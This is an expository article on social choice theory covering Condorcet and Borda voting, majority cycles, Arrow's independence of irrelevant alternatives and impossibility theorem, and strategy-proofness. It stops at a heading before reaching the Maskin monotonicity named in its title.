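# Maskin monotonicity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and Condorcet-consistent voting rules

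## Majority contests, cycles and the rival rules of Condorcet and Borda, 1781 to 1785

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. Economists, political scientists and philosophers gave it its modern form in the middle of the twentieth century, but some of its central problems come from Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, two members of the Paris Academy of Sciences who wrote about elections in the 1780s. Condorcet proposed comparing candidates two at a time and electing whoever beats every rival by a majority. A voting rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it elects this candidate, and nobody else, whenever there is one.

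Two well-known conditions on voting rules clash with the aim of electing a candidate who beats all the others. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, in the form that the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it in 1951, requires the social comparison of two options to depend only on how voters rank those two. Maskin monotonicity, which the economist Eric Maskin introduced in the 1970s, requires a winner to stay a winner when rankings change, as long as no voter moves another option from below it to above it. The definitions and three-voter example below show how these modest-looking conditions can conflict with that aim.

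### Profiles and rules

A *profile* is a list of every voter's ranking of the alternatives. The ranking abc has a on top, b in the middle and c at the bottom, so "abc, bca, cab" is a profile for three voters. Rankings here contain no ties unless the text says so. The *domain* of a rule is the set of rankings or profiles it must handle. Three alternatives allow six rankings, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and a rule with an unrestricted domain must return a result for all of them.

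A *social choice rule* assigns to each profile a non-empty set of winners, which allows ties. A *social choice function* always selects exactly one winner. A *social welfare function* produces a complete social ranking of the alternatives, with ties allowed. Usage varies, and Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, uses "social choice function" for a rule whose output is a set.

Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives restricts how a social ranking may change, so it applies only to rules that produce a ranking, whereas Maskin monotonicity concerns only winners. Requiring a single winner also creates a difficulty when votes are evenly balanced.

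### The Condorcet winner

Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda gave an example with 21 electors in which this rule elects a candidate whom most of them rank last. One elector has the ranking abc, seven have acb, seven bca and six cba. Plurality elects a, with 8 votes against 7 for b and 6 for c. The other 13 electors all rank a last, so a would lose a two-candidate contest against either b or c by 13 to 8. Borda compared b and c to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

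In this profile c also beats b by 13 to 8, so c is the *Condorcet winner*, an alternative that beats every other in a majority contest of two. No profile can have more than one, since each would have to beat the other. Some authors let ties count. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, require only that at least half the voters side with the candidate in each contest. Grossi calls such a candidate a *weak* Condorcet winner. If there are two voters, and one ranks a above b while the other ranks b above a, both alternatives are weak Condorcet winners but neither meets the strict definition. The two definitions coincide when the number of voters is odd and their rankings contain no ties.

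A social choice rule is Condorcet-consistent if it chooses only the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. A social welfare function is Condorcet-consistent if it ranks that alternative alone at the top.

### Three voters and a cycle

A Condorcet winner need not exist. Take the profile abc, bca, cab, and hold the three contests one by one.

| Contest | Voter 1 (abc) | Voter 2 (bca) | Voter 3 (cab) | Result |
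|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | b | a | a wins 2–1 |
| b against c | b | b | c | b wins 2–1 |
| c against a | a | c | c | c wins 2–1 |

Majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. In 1785 Condorcet published the discovery that such a *majority cycle* can occur. Each voter has an orderly ranking with a best element, and the cycle appears only when the majority verdicts are taken together. *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the same three rankings to show that any one voter's preferences can be maximised but the majority's cannot, because for every alternative there is another that most voters prefer.

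A majority cycle can arise even when the groups of voters differ in size. In an example from Dasgupta and Maskin, with the candidates renamed, 35 per cent of voters rank abc, 33 per cent bca and 32 per cent cab. Here a beats b with 67 per cent, b beats c with 68 per cent and c beats a with 65 per cent. Whichever candidate wins, about two thirds of the voters prefer the same other candidate.

Condorcet thought of a vote as evidence about which candidate is really better, so that a larger majority is more likely to be right. When majorities form a cycle, he advised disregarding the less probable propositions, which at least produces "a lesser injustice between the Candidates, considered two by two", in the translation published by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). In the lopsided cycle, this means dropping the 65 per cent majority for c over a. The majorities for a over b and b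 over c remain, so a wins. His proposal doesn't settle the three-voter cycle, because all three majorities are the same size.

### The Borda count

Borda's own remedy for the faults of plurality was to give points for places. With m alternatives, the *Borda count* awards m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for last, and ranks the alternatives by total points. (Borda gave the last place 1 point rather than 0, which adds the same amount to every total.)

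Borda justified equal steps between places by our ignorance of the actual gaps. An elector who writes abc tells us that b lies between a and c in merit, and we have no reason to put b nearer to one than to the other. He added that, since the electors are equals, a given place must be worth the same on every ballot. The argument from ignorance is weaker than it looks, because not knowing the size of two gaps is different from knowing that they are equal. But giving points to places requires some convention, and this one is useful because, as Borda proved, an alternative's points equal the total number of votes it receives across all its pairwise contests. In the 21-elector example, c receives 13 + 13 = 26 votes, b receives 13 + 8 = 21 and a receives 8 + 8 = 16, so here the Borda count and Condorcet's test agree on c.

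They need not agree. Let three voters rank abc and two rank bca. Then a beats b by 3 to 2 and beats c by 3 to 2, so a is the Condorcet winner; it is even the favourite of an outright majority. The points are:

- a: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
- b: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
- c: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

The Borda count elects b by one point, because a gets 3 votes against each rival, 6 in all, while b gets 2 against a and all 5 against c, 7 in all. Condorcet looked at which contests a candidate wins, whereas Borda in effect added up the votes, so b's 5–0 win over c can make up for its 3–2 loss to a.

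### What divided the two men

The historian Éric Brian, in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents* (2008), saw no evidence of a scientific exchange between the two men, although they belonged to hostile camps in the Academy. Dasgupta and Maskin describe Borda as Condorcet's "intellectual archrival", and accounts of the period often suggest a debate. In Brian's reconstruction, Condorcet told the Academy on 14 July 1784 that he would publish a book on majority decisions. A week later Borda read his memoir and claimed to have presented its ideas in 1770, but no historian has found a trace of that earlier presentation. Condorcet, who edited the Academy's publications as its Permanent Secretary, added the memoir to the volume then in press. That volume was the one for 1781, so the memoir usually carries that date.

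Condorcet commented on the method in his 1785 book, the *Essai*, crediting it to an unnamed "celebrated Geometer". In the passage, which Barnett translates in *The French Connection*, Condorcet allowed that the method is very simple and avoids many faults of ordinary elections, but said it can still go against the true majority. His example has 81 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | abc |
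| 1 | acb |
| 29 | bac |
| 10 | bca |
| 10 | cab |
| 1 | cba |

Here a beats b by 41 to 40 and c by 60 to 21, so a is the Condorcet winner, yet b wins the Borda count by 109 points to 101. Since a has 31 first places and 39 seconds, while b has 39 firsts and 31 seconds, b finishes ahead of a under any scale that gives more points for a first place than for a second, and ties with a if both places earn the same. If failing to elect a alone is a fault, every method that scores by position shares it.

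Whether this is a fault remains in dispute. The mathematician Donald Saari has defended b's victory by dividing the 81 ballots into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* sets out his argument. Thirty of the voters form ten copies of the three-voter cycle abc, bca, cab. Three more form the reverse cycle acb, cba, bac. The alternatives are placed symmetrically within each group, so Saari treats the ballots in each group as cancelling out. That leaves 20 voters with abc and 28 with bac, so b beats a by 28 to 20.

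The Borda count cancels cycles automatically, because each copy of a cycle gives every alternative the same number of points. Majority comparison does not cancel them, so each copy of abc, bca, cab adds one vote to a's margin over b. Ten copies put a ahead by 10, the reverse cycle reduces that lead by 1 and the remaining 48 voters reduce it by 8, so a wins by one vote. a's whole lead over b therefore comes from voters whom Saari would set aside. A defender of Condorcet can answer that 20 of the 30 voters in those ten copies do prefer a to b, and that symmetry among three alternatives is no reason to ignore them when the question is a against b. The underlying disagreement is about whether c's place on the ballots tells us anything about how a compares with b. Arrow's condition would later turn the answer "no" into a formal requirement.

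### Why the difficulty starts at three

None of this arises with two alternatives, and a theorem shows how secure majority rule is in that case. The theorem uses conditions that recur throughout the subject. *Anonymity* requires that the outcome stay the same when voters exchange ballots. *Neutrality* requires that if the alternatives swap names on every ballot, they also swap names in the outcome. The *Pareto principle* requires that an alternative lose if every voter prefers the same other alternative to it.

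May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, added *positive responsiveness*, which requires that if x wins or ties, and then some voter moves x up while nobody moves it down, x becomes the only winner. May's theorem is that, for two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive.

The proof is simplest when no voter ranks the two candidates equally. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters on each side matters. Suppose a rule lets y win or tie although more voters support x. Neutrality implies that x would also win or tie with only the smaller number of supporters. If voters then switch to x until it has the larger number, positive responsiveness makes x the sole winner, which contradicts the supposition. If support is equal, neutrality rules out a sole winner, so the outcome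 is a tie. May's own version also covered indifferent voters. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, presents it as a function that takes a 1, 0 or −1 from each voter and returns one of these values for the group.

In the three-voter cycle, May's conditions permit only the majority verdict on each pair of alternatives taken alone, but no ranking is consistent with all three verdicts.

The cycle also shows that a social choice function, which must pick a single winner, has to favour some voter or some alternative if it covers this profile. Suppose the function picks a when the ballots are abc, bca and cab. If we rename a as b, b as c and c as a on every ballot, the ballots become bca, cab and abc. These are the same three ballots cast by different voters, so anonymity requires that a still win. But neutrality requires that b win, because a has been renamed b. The same argument applies if the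 function picks b or c. A social choice rule can avoid the problem by declaring a three-way tie.

Voters faced three-way choices long before anyone analysed them mathematically. McLean (2019) writes in *Precursors to Public Choice* that the principal writers on Athenian democracy discussed only votes between two options, and that the earliest known theorist of a three-way choice is Pliny the Younger, writing around the year 105. The Roman Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute the freedmen of a man found dead. The senators who favoured acquittal, including Pliny, were the largest group but not a majority, so Pliny asked for a three-way vote. The leader of the execution group then led his followers to join the supporters of banishment, which won. McLean thinks banishment was probably the Condorcet winner anyway.

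### Four Condorcet-consistent rules

Condorcet's test doesn't pick a winner when no candidate passes it, and theorists have proposed many rules for that case. The table lists four common ones, and its last column gives their winners in the cycle where 35 per cent of voters rank the candidates abc, 33 per cent bca and 32 per cent cab.

| Rule | Definition | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Elect the alternatives with the most majority wins minus majority defeats | a, b, c |
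| Top cycle (Smith set) | Elect the smallest set whose members all beat every alternative outside it | a, b, c |
| Minimax | Elect the alternatives whose heaviest majority defeat is lightest | a |
| Kemeny | Find the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings, adding up disagreements over pairs, and elect its top alternative | a |

Copeland's rule and the top cycle use only the direction of each majority, so they give the same result for this cycle as for the symmetrical one. Minimax and Kemeny's rule also use the size of each majority, and both elect a, whose one defeat is the narrowest of the three. For the symmetrical three-voter profile, all four rules return a three-way tie.

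All four rules elect the Condorcet winner alone whenever one exists, so they can differ only at profiles without one. Independence and Maskin monotonicity remove much of a designer's freedom to choose winners at cyclic profiles, because each condition links the outcome at one profile to the outcomes at others, and changing a single ballot can turn a cycle into a profile with a Condorcet winner. If voter 2 in the three-voter cycle swaps c and a, changing bca to bac, then a beats both b and c by 2 to 1.

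## Arrow's independence condition and its clash with majority comparison, 1951 to 1973

Condorcet, Borda and most of their successors studied how particular voting rules behaved. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that an acceptable method should have and asked which methods have all of them. He found that none do when there are three or more alternatives. His proof relies most heavily on the property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

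### One pair, two profiles

The standard form of the condition, *pairwise IIA*, compares two profiles. Let f be a social welfare function, and let P and P* be any two profiles in its domain. If every voter ranks x against y in P just as they do in P*, then f must rank x against y in the same way at both profiles. The voters may have changed their minds about everything else. Here are two profiles that agree on a and c:

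| Voter | First profile | Second profile | Prefers, in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abc | bac | a to c |
| 2 | bca | cab | c to a |
| 3 | cab | bca | c to a |

Majority comparison satisfies the condition because it ranks a and c using only the votes for one against the other, and c wins by 2 to 1 in both profiles. The Borda count violates it. In the first profile all three alternatives have 3 points, so a and c tie. In the second, b has 4 points, c has 3 and a has 2, so c finishes above a, even though only b has moved and every voter still ranks a and c in the same order.

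The "irrelevant" alternative b is a candidate in both profiles, but people rank it differently in each. Blin (1976) therefore suggested in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives* that "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name for the condition.

A social welfare function that satisfies pairwise IIA breaks up into separate rules, one for each pair of alternatives. The rule for x and y takes individuals' preferences between the two and returns a social preference. Arrow regarded this as voting in a generalised sense, because the rule need not be majority voting and may differ from pair to pair. A club could require a two-thirds majority for one change and a simple majority for another. The rule for a pair can also depend on facts other than preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that favours a transfer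 from a rich man to a poor one but opposes a transfer from poor to rich, even if the two men's preferences have the same pattern in both cases.

Condorcet had reasoned similarly. In Blin's account, he treated a ballot abc as three statements (a over b, b over c, a over c) and wanted the verdict on each pair to depend only on the statements about that pair.

When voters may be indifferent, pairwise IIA is commonly misstated as requiring the same social verdict whenever the same voters find x *at least as good as* y. Suppose x is a reform and y the status quo. Everyone finds x at least as good as y both when everyone prefers x and when everyone is indifferent, so the misstated condition requires the same verdict in both cases. It therefore rules out a policy of adopting reforms that everyone prefers and otherwise keeping the status quo. Pairwise IIA permits that policy because the voters' preferences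 between x and y differ in the two cases.

### The dead candidate

Arrow stated his condition for an "environment" S, the set of options actually available, rather than for pairs. He wrote C(S) for the options in S that no other member of S outranks in the social ordering. His *choice version* requires C(S) to be the same at any two profiles if each voter ranks the members of S the same way in both. As long as choices come from a social ordering, this is equivalent to pairwise IIA. Setting S = {x, y} gives the pairwise condition, and the pairwise condition implies the choice version because C(S) depends only on social comparisons between pairs in S.

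*Contraction IIA* is a different condition that is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It goes back to the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, and Dasgupta and Maskin apply it to voting. It concerns what happens when the list of candidates shrinks and the voters' rankings stay fixed, whereas Arrow's condition varies the rankings over a fixed list. If x wins from a list Y and also belongs to a shorter list Y′ drawn from Y, then x must win from Y′.

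Arrow himself helped people confuse the two conditions. He imagined a candidate dying after the poll and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people had ranked the dead candidate. He offered this example in support of his choice version, yet on the natural reading it involves only one profile, because everyone's preferences stay the same while the list of candidates gets shorter.

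His numerical example has the same form. With the candidates renamed, two voters rank abcd and one ranks cdab. The Borda count elects a with 7 points, against 5 for c, 4 for b and 2 for d. If we delete b and count again, a and c tie on 4 points each. Arrow objected to this change, especially since every voter ranks b below a. But his objection relies on contraction IIA, because deleting b does not change the voters' rankings of the other candidates.

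A second set of ballots shows how the two conditions differ. Suppose b has died. The returning officers can either keep the points from the four-way count or cross b off the ballots and count again. In the right-hand column, every voter has moved b but keeps a, c and d in the same order.

| After b's death | Ballots abcd, abcd, cdab | Ballots bacd, bacd, cbda |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original points | a 7, c 5, d 2: a wins | a 4, c 5, d 1: c wins |
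| Cross b off and recount | a 4, c 4, d 1: a and c tie | a 4, c 4, d 1: a and c tie |

Keeping the original points satisfies contraction IIA, since removing losers doesn't change the other totals. But it violates Arrow's condition, because the choice among the three survivors depends on where voters ranked the dead candidate. Recounting satisfies Arrow's choice version but violates contraction IIA, since a wins outright with b on the list and only ties without b. So neither condition implies the other. Recounting also violates Arrow's assumption that choices from every list come from one social ordering.

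According to Blin, the economist Charles Plott and the philosopher Bengt Hansson noticed that the example does not illustrate Arrow's condition. In 1973 Hansson argued that Arrow had mistaken his condition for another, and Paramesh Ray distinguished Arrow's condition from similarly named conditions in economics and psychology. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow in 1991, arguing that he had in mind a further condition, which they called regularity, and that his formal model was too simple to express it.

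The defence has some merit. Arrow's sentence about the surviving candidates, taken alone, does require that the choice among a, c and d not depend on where voters rank b, and the recount in the table satisfies that requirement. The numerical example is harder to defend.

Blin also considered connecting the story with the condition by supposing that the list of options affects how people rank them. A diner who prefers steak to spaghetti in an unknown restaurant may switch on learning that it also serves lobster, because lobster suggests a good kitchen. Changing the list would then change the profile too. But Arrow took preferences as given, so this assumption does not connect the story as he told it with the condition.

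### Arrow's theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns social welfare functions for at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, at least two. No such function satisfies all four of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the function accepts every profile.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter prefers x to y, the social ranking places x above y.
- *Pairwise IIA*.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no voter is such that, for every x and y, the social ranking places x above y whenever that voter prefers x to y.

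A social welfare function always returns a ranking, so its output is transitive, meaning that if x is at least as high as y, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z. With three voters, majority comparison meets the four listed conditions and fails to be a social welfare function only because its output can be a cycle.

One way to prove the theorem is to assume the first three conditions and find a dictator. A coalition of voters is *decisive* for x over y if x ranks above y socially whenever all its members prefer x to y. It is *weakly decisive* for x over y if x ranks above y socially whenever all its members prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. By pairwise IIA, if x ranks above y socially in one profile where the voters divide this way, it does so in every such profile, so one profile is enough to establish weak decisiveness.

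The first step is to show that a coalition that is weakly decisive for one pair of alternatives is decisive for every pair. Suppose a coalition G is weakly decisive for a over b, and let c be any third alternative. Suppose the members of G rank abc, and everyone else puts b first, with a and c below it in either order. (Any further alternatives can go at the bottom.) Then a is socially above b because G is weakly decisive for that pair, and b is socially above c because everyone prefers b to c. By transitivity, a is socially above c. This holds however those outside G rank a and c, so by pairwise IIA a is socially above c whenever all members of G prefer a to c. G is therefore decisive for a over c.

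A symmetric argument shows that G is decisive for c over b. This time the members of G rank c above a and a above b, and everyone else ranks a below both b and c. Weak Pareto puts c above a, G's power puts a above b, and transitivity puts c above b, however the others rank b and c. We can therefore replace either member of the original pair with a third alternative, and by repeating this we can reach every pair in both directions. For example, from a over b we get a over c, then b over c, then b over a.

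Now look for the smallest coalition with this power. The coalition of all voters is decisive for every pair, by weak Pareto. Among the coalitions that are decisive for every pair, take one with as few members as possible, G, and suppose that it has more than one member. Divide it into two non-empty parts, G₁ and G₂, and consider this profile:

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G₁ | abc |
| G₂ | bca |
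| Everyone else | cab |

These are the rankings of the three-voter majority cycle, with groups in place of single voters. Everyone in G prefers b to c, so b is socially above c. Only G₂ prefers b to a. If b were socially above a, G₂ would be weakly decisive for b over a and hence decisive for every pair, which is impossible because G₂ is smaller than G. So a is at least as high as b, and since b is above c, a is above c. Only G₁ prefers a to c, so G₁ is weakly decisive for a over c and hence decisive for every pair, although it too is smaller than G. This contradiction shows that G has just one member, who is a dictator.

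When a group prevails on a pair at one profile, the proof uses pairwise IIA to infer that the group has power over that pair in general. Without this condition, G₁'s victory on a against c at one profile would not show that it prevails at others. The Borda count, for example, satisfies the other three conditions, but a small group can prevail on a pair at one profile under it without having power over that pair in general.

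### Condorcet consistency against pairwise IIA

If a social welfare function has to rank a Condorcet winner alone at the top, a shorter argument shows that it can't satisfy pairwise IIA. Suppose majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Let x and y be any two alternatives with a majority for x over y, and move every other alternative to the bottom of every ballot, keeping each voter's order of x and y. Now x beats y by the same majority as before and beats everything else unanimously, so x is the Condorcet winner and ranks above y. Since no voter's preference between x and y has changed, pairwise IIA implies that x also ranked above y at the original profile. Applying this to all three pairs puts a above b, b above c and c above a, which contradicts transitivity.

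In the three-voter cycle abc, bca, cab, the argument runs three times:

| Pair | Profile after moving the other alternative down | Condorcet winner | Verdict carried back to the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | abc, bac, abc | a | a above b |
| b and c | bca, bca, cba | b | b above c |
| c and a | acb, cab, cab | c | c above a |

The social ranking would have to place a above b, b above c and c above a, which no ranking can do. A function that is Condorcet-consistent and satisfies pairwise IIA therefore cannot return a ranking when majority preferences form this cycle.

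Copeland's rule does return a ranking, but it violates pairwise IIA. It ties all three alternatives at the cycle and ranks a above b at abc, bac, abc, although the votes on a and b are the same in both profiles. Every Condorcet-consistent social welfare function violates the condition on at least one of the three pairs in the table.

This argument assumes nothing about dictatorship, anonymity, neutrality or the Pareto principle. Its domain assumption is also weak, since it uses only four profiles, the cyclic one and the three derived from it. It does not use transitivity either. It derives a cycle of strict social preferences, so the conflict remains even if we require social preference only to be *acyclic*, meaning free of such cycles.

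The argument needs a strict majority cycle, which three alternatives can form with three voters or with five or more, but not with four. With four voters, each of the three majorities would need at least 3 votes, or 9 in all, but a voter with a transitive ranking can support at most two of the majorities, which gives at most 8. Arrow's theorem still establishes the conflict for four voters and three alternatives, provided that the output must be transitive. Condorcet consistency and pairwise IIA together imply weak Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, moving the other alternatives below both makes x the Condorcet winner, so x must rank above y, and by IIA it must also do so in the original profile. The two conditions also exclude a dictator, because the other three voters can outvote any one voter. With only two voters there is no conflict, because a Condorcet winner is both voters' favourite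 and a dictatorship ranks it first.

### Condorcet consistency against contraction IIA

A Condorcet-consistent rule that works for every list of candidates must violate contraction IIA at the three-voter cycle. Suppose the rule elects a. Removing b leaves a against c, and c wins by 2 to 1, so the rule must now elect c, even though b had lost. Similarly, if the rule elects b, removing c makes a the winner, and if it elects c, removing a makes b the winner.

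The same thing happens at any profile without a Condorcet winner if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent. Any single winner must lose a majority contest to some other candidate, who wins once the rest are dropped. In the cycle with groups of 35, 33 and 32 per cent, minimax and Kemeny's rule elect a, but if b withdraws, c defeats a with 65 per cent of the vote.

This argument doesn't use a social ranking, so it also applies to rules that only select winners. But it assumes that the majority test applies to every list, including lists of two.

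A rule that allows ties can partly avoid this conflict. If it declares a, b and c joint winners at the cycle, there is no loser to remove. The top cycle avoids the conflict consistently, because removing candidates outside it never changes it. But many writers use a stronger condition, which requires every winner who remains on the list to stay a winner, whoever else leaves. The three-way tie violates this condition, because c becomes the only winner when b leaves.

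### What weaker demands on social preference allow

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow, by requiring a social ordering, had applied a standard of individual rationality to groups. In the 1963 second edition of his book, Arrow gave a different reason for requiring transitivity, arguing that it makes a group's final choice independent of the path taken to reach it.

Plott developed this idea in 1973. Suppose a committee divides the alternatives into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses among the winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the majority cycle to show that the final choice can depend on how the committee divides the alternatives. If the committee begins with the sets {a, b} and {b, c}, it picks a and b, and then a. If it begins with {a, c} and {b, c}, it picks c and b, and then b.

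Plott also found that path independence requires only strict social preference to be transitive, not social ties. With such *quasi-transitive* preferences, x can tie with y and y with z while x ranks above z. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had shown in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions. His example ranks one alternative above another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, and treats the two as tied if voters disagree or are all indifferent. In the three-voter cycle, all three alternatives tie because the voters disagree about every pair. Sen noted that people would not generally find the rule attractive, since a single dissenter can turn any strict social preference into a tie.

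In a paper written in 1969 but published only in 2014, Allan Gibbard proved that if social preference is quasi-transitive and Arrow's other conditions hold, there must be an *oligarchy*. This is a group of voters such that society prefers x to y whenever all of them do, and cannot strictly prefer y to x if even one of them prefers x to y. Gibbard called these "liberum veto" oligarchies, after the right of any single member of the old Polish parliament to block a measure. In Sen's rule every voter is an oligarch, and a dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member.

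Relaxing transitivity thus gives Arrow's problem some new solutions, though poor ones. None of them is Condorcet-consistent, because the direct argument already rules out every acyclic social preference at a majority cycle. An oligarchy can also fail the majority test on a single pair of alternatives. If one of three voters is an oligarch who prefers b to a, and the other two prefer a to b, a majority supports a, but society cannot rank a above b. A single veto can keep even a Condorcet winner from being ranked alone at the top.

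### Arrow's theorem as a general form of Condorcet's paradox

Textbooks often introduce Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's cycle and then prove it by showing that some voter must be a dictator. In *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, D'Antoni (2024) instead takes any non-dictatorial pairwise rule that respects unanimity and constructs a profile at which the rule produces a cycle. He assumes that voters' rankings have no ties.

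With three voters and three alternatives, one can check every case. There are 6²¹⁶ functions from the 216 profiles to the six rankings, a number with 169 digits, but pairwise IIA and the Pareto condition rule out almost all of them. The same rule must apply to every pair, since otherwise some profile produces a cycle. Three voters can divide over a pair in eight ways. The Pareto condition determines the result in the two unanimous cases. The other six form three pairs of opposites, so that, for example, the result when voter 1 opposes voters 2 and 3 also fixes the result when they swap sides. This leaves three free choices, and therefore 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

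Three of the eight rules are dictatorships, which never produce a cycle. Majority rule produces one when the ballots are abc, bca and cab. On the same ballots, "minority rule", which follows the smaller side unless everyone agrees, produces the reverse cycle. Each of the other three rules does the opposite of what one particular voter wants, except when all three voters agree. If that voter is voter 1, the ballots cba, bca and cab produce a cycle. Voter 1 prefers b to a and c to b, and neither preference is unanimous, so society ranks a above b and b above c. But everyone prefers c to a, so society also ranks c above a.

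For larger electorates, D'Antoni takes a smallest winning coalition G, one that can impose its preference on a pair while no smaller group inside it can. If G has two or more members, he splits it into two parts and supposes that the first ranks abc, the second cab, and everyone outside G bca. All of G prefers a to b, so a ranks above b. Everyone except the second part of G prefers b to c. That part cannot win on its own, so its opponents win and b ranks above c. Everyone except the first part prefers c to a, so by the same reasoning c ranks above a.

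If instead a single voter can win alone but is not a dictator, some coalition H without that voter can also win. Let the single voter rank cab, the members of H bca, and any others cba. The single voter imposes a over b, H imposes b over c, and everyone prefers c to a.

The split in the first case resembles the one in the decisive-coalition proof. But here, for each non-dictatorial rule, the procedure gives a specific profile on which that rule fails. For majority rule with seven voters, it gives three ballots of bca, three of cab and one of abc. Majorities of 4 to 3 then prefer a to b and b to c, and a majority of 6 to 1 prefers c to a.

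Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extended the method to voters who may be indifferent. They also proved that a non-dictatorial function satisfying the Pareto condition and pairwise IIA on the unrestricted domain must, at some profile, produce a cycle through every alternative. This strengthens the conclusion, because a cycle among only three alternatives could leave a fourth ranked above them all as society's clear first choice. For majority rule with three voters and four alternatives, their construction gives the ballots abcd, dacb and bcda. Majorities of 2 to 1 prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, so no alternative is best.

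The newer proofs add less for Condorcet-consistent functions, because the direct argument had already shown where their cycles occur. Pairwise IIA forces these functions to follow the majority on every pair, so their cycles are exactly the majority cycles. The newer proofs matter more for rules such as the reversed dictatorships, which cycle at profiles where majority comparison does not. One such profile consists of the ballots cba, bca and cab, where c is the Condorcet winner.

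If social preference has to be transitive, the cycle "a over b, b over c, c over a" implies its own reverse. The first and second links give a over c, the second and third give b over a, and the third and first give c over b. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) therefore treats the two cycles on three alternatives as a single contradiction.

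Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, express this identification geometrically. They build a surface from the rankings of three alternatives and add pieces for the two cycles. If the cycles count as different and legitimate, as they do among the moves of rock-paper-scissors, the result is a sphere. If they count as one contradiction, the pieces must be glued together with a twist, and the result is a projective plane. This surface is non-orientable, so a clockwise arrow can travel around it and come back anticlockwise, as on a Möbius strip. Arrow's theorem is then equivalent to a statement about whether a surface derived from the social welfare function is orientable. They present this as a reformulation of the theorem and do not claim an independent proof.

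## Strategic voting and rules that name a single winner, 1973 to 1977

Arrow's theorem assumes that ballots report what voters truly want. Arrow knew that voters might do better by misreporting, and in a passage that Blin quotes he wrote that "there still remains the problem of devising rules of the game" that make rational people express their true tastes. He left that problem to others. In the early 1970s two researchers showed that, with three or more alternatives, the only single-winner rules that solve it either give one voter full control of the outcome or allow at most two of the alternatives to win.

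### A gain from misreporting

A social choice function is *strategy-proof* if no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. If a voter's true ballot leads to x and a false ballot leads to y, with everyone else's ballots unchanged, the voter must not prefer y to x. This must hold for every profile, every voter and every false ballot. Voters need not guess what others will do, because the true ballot is always at least as good for them as any other.

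With three voters and three alternatives, no Condorcet-consistent social choice function is strategy-proof. The cycle abc, bca, cab proves this. Whichever alternative the function selects, one voter ranks it last. That voter can make their second choice the Condorcet winner by reporting it as their first, and they prefer that outcome.

| Winner at the cycle | Voter who ranks it last | False ballot | Condorcet winner after the change |
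|---|---|---|---|
| a | Voter 2 (bca) | cba | c |
| b | Voter 3 (cab) | acb | a |
| c | Voter 1 (abc) | bac | b |

In each row, the voter moves their second choice to the top of their ranking, and it wins instead of their last choice. The argument extends to every larger odd number of voters, because adding two voters with opposite rankings, such as abc and cba, does not change the majority margins.

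One ballot seldom decides a large election, but a group of voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the cycle with groups of 35, 33 and 32 per cent, minimax elects a. Suppose voters making up 19 of the 33 percentage points change their ballots from bca to cba. Then c wins, because it beats b with 51 per cent and a with 65 per cent. Everyone who misreported prefers c to a.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

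The difficulty extends beyond Condorcet-consistent rules. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to social choice functions that accept every profile of strict rankings and under which at least three alternatives can win. Any such function that is strategy-proof is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

The theorem would be false without the clause about three possible winners. If a function always elects a, no voter can gain by lying. Nor can a voter gain by lying in a majority vote between a and b that ignores all other candidates, since a false vote can only help the candidate the voter likes less.

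In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) showed that using another kind of ballot, with points or several rounds, does not eliminate the incentive to vote strategically. His result concerns *game forms*, which are games with the players' utilities left out. Each player picks a strategy from some list, which need not be a list of rankings, and the strategies together determine an outcome. Gibbard proved that only a trivial game form can guarantee that, whatever the players' utilities, each player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. His proof covers procedures without an element of chance. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), he showed that a strategy-proof scheme that uses chance must amount to a lottery over schemes in which either only one person can affect the outcome or only two alternatives are possible.

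Mark Satterthwaite, then a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin, reached the theorem independently in his 1973 thesis. According to Eichinger (2009), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, Satterthwaite had read Gibbard's proof by the time he wrote the paper he published in 1975.

### Strong positive association

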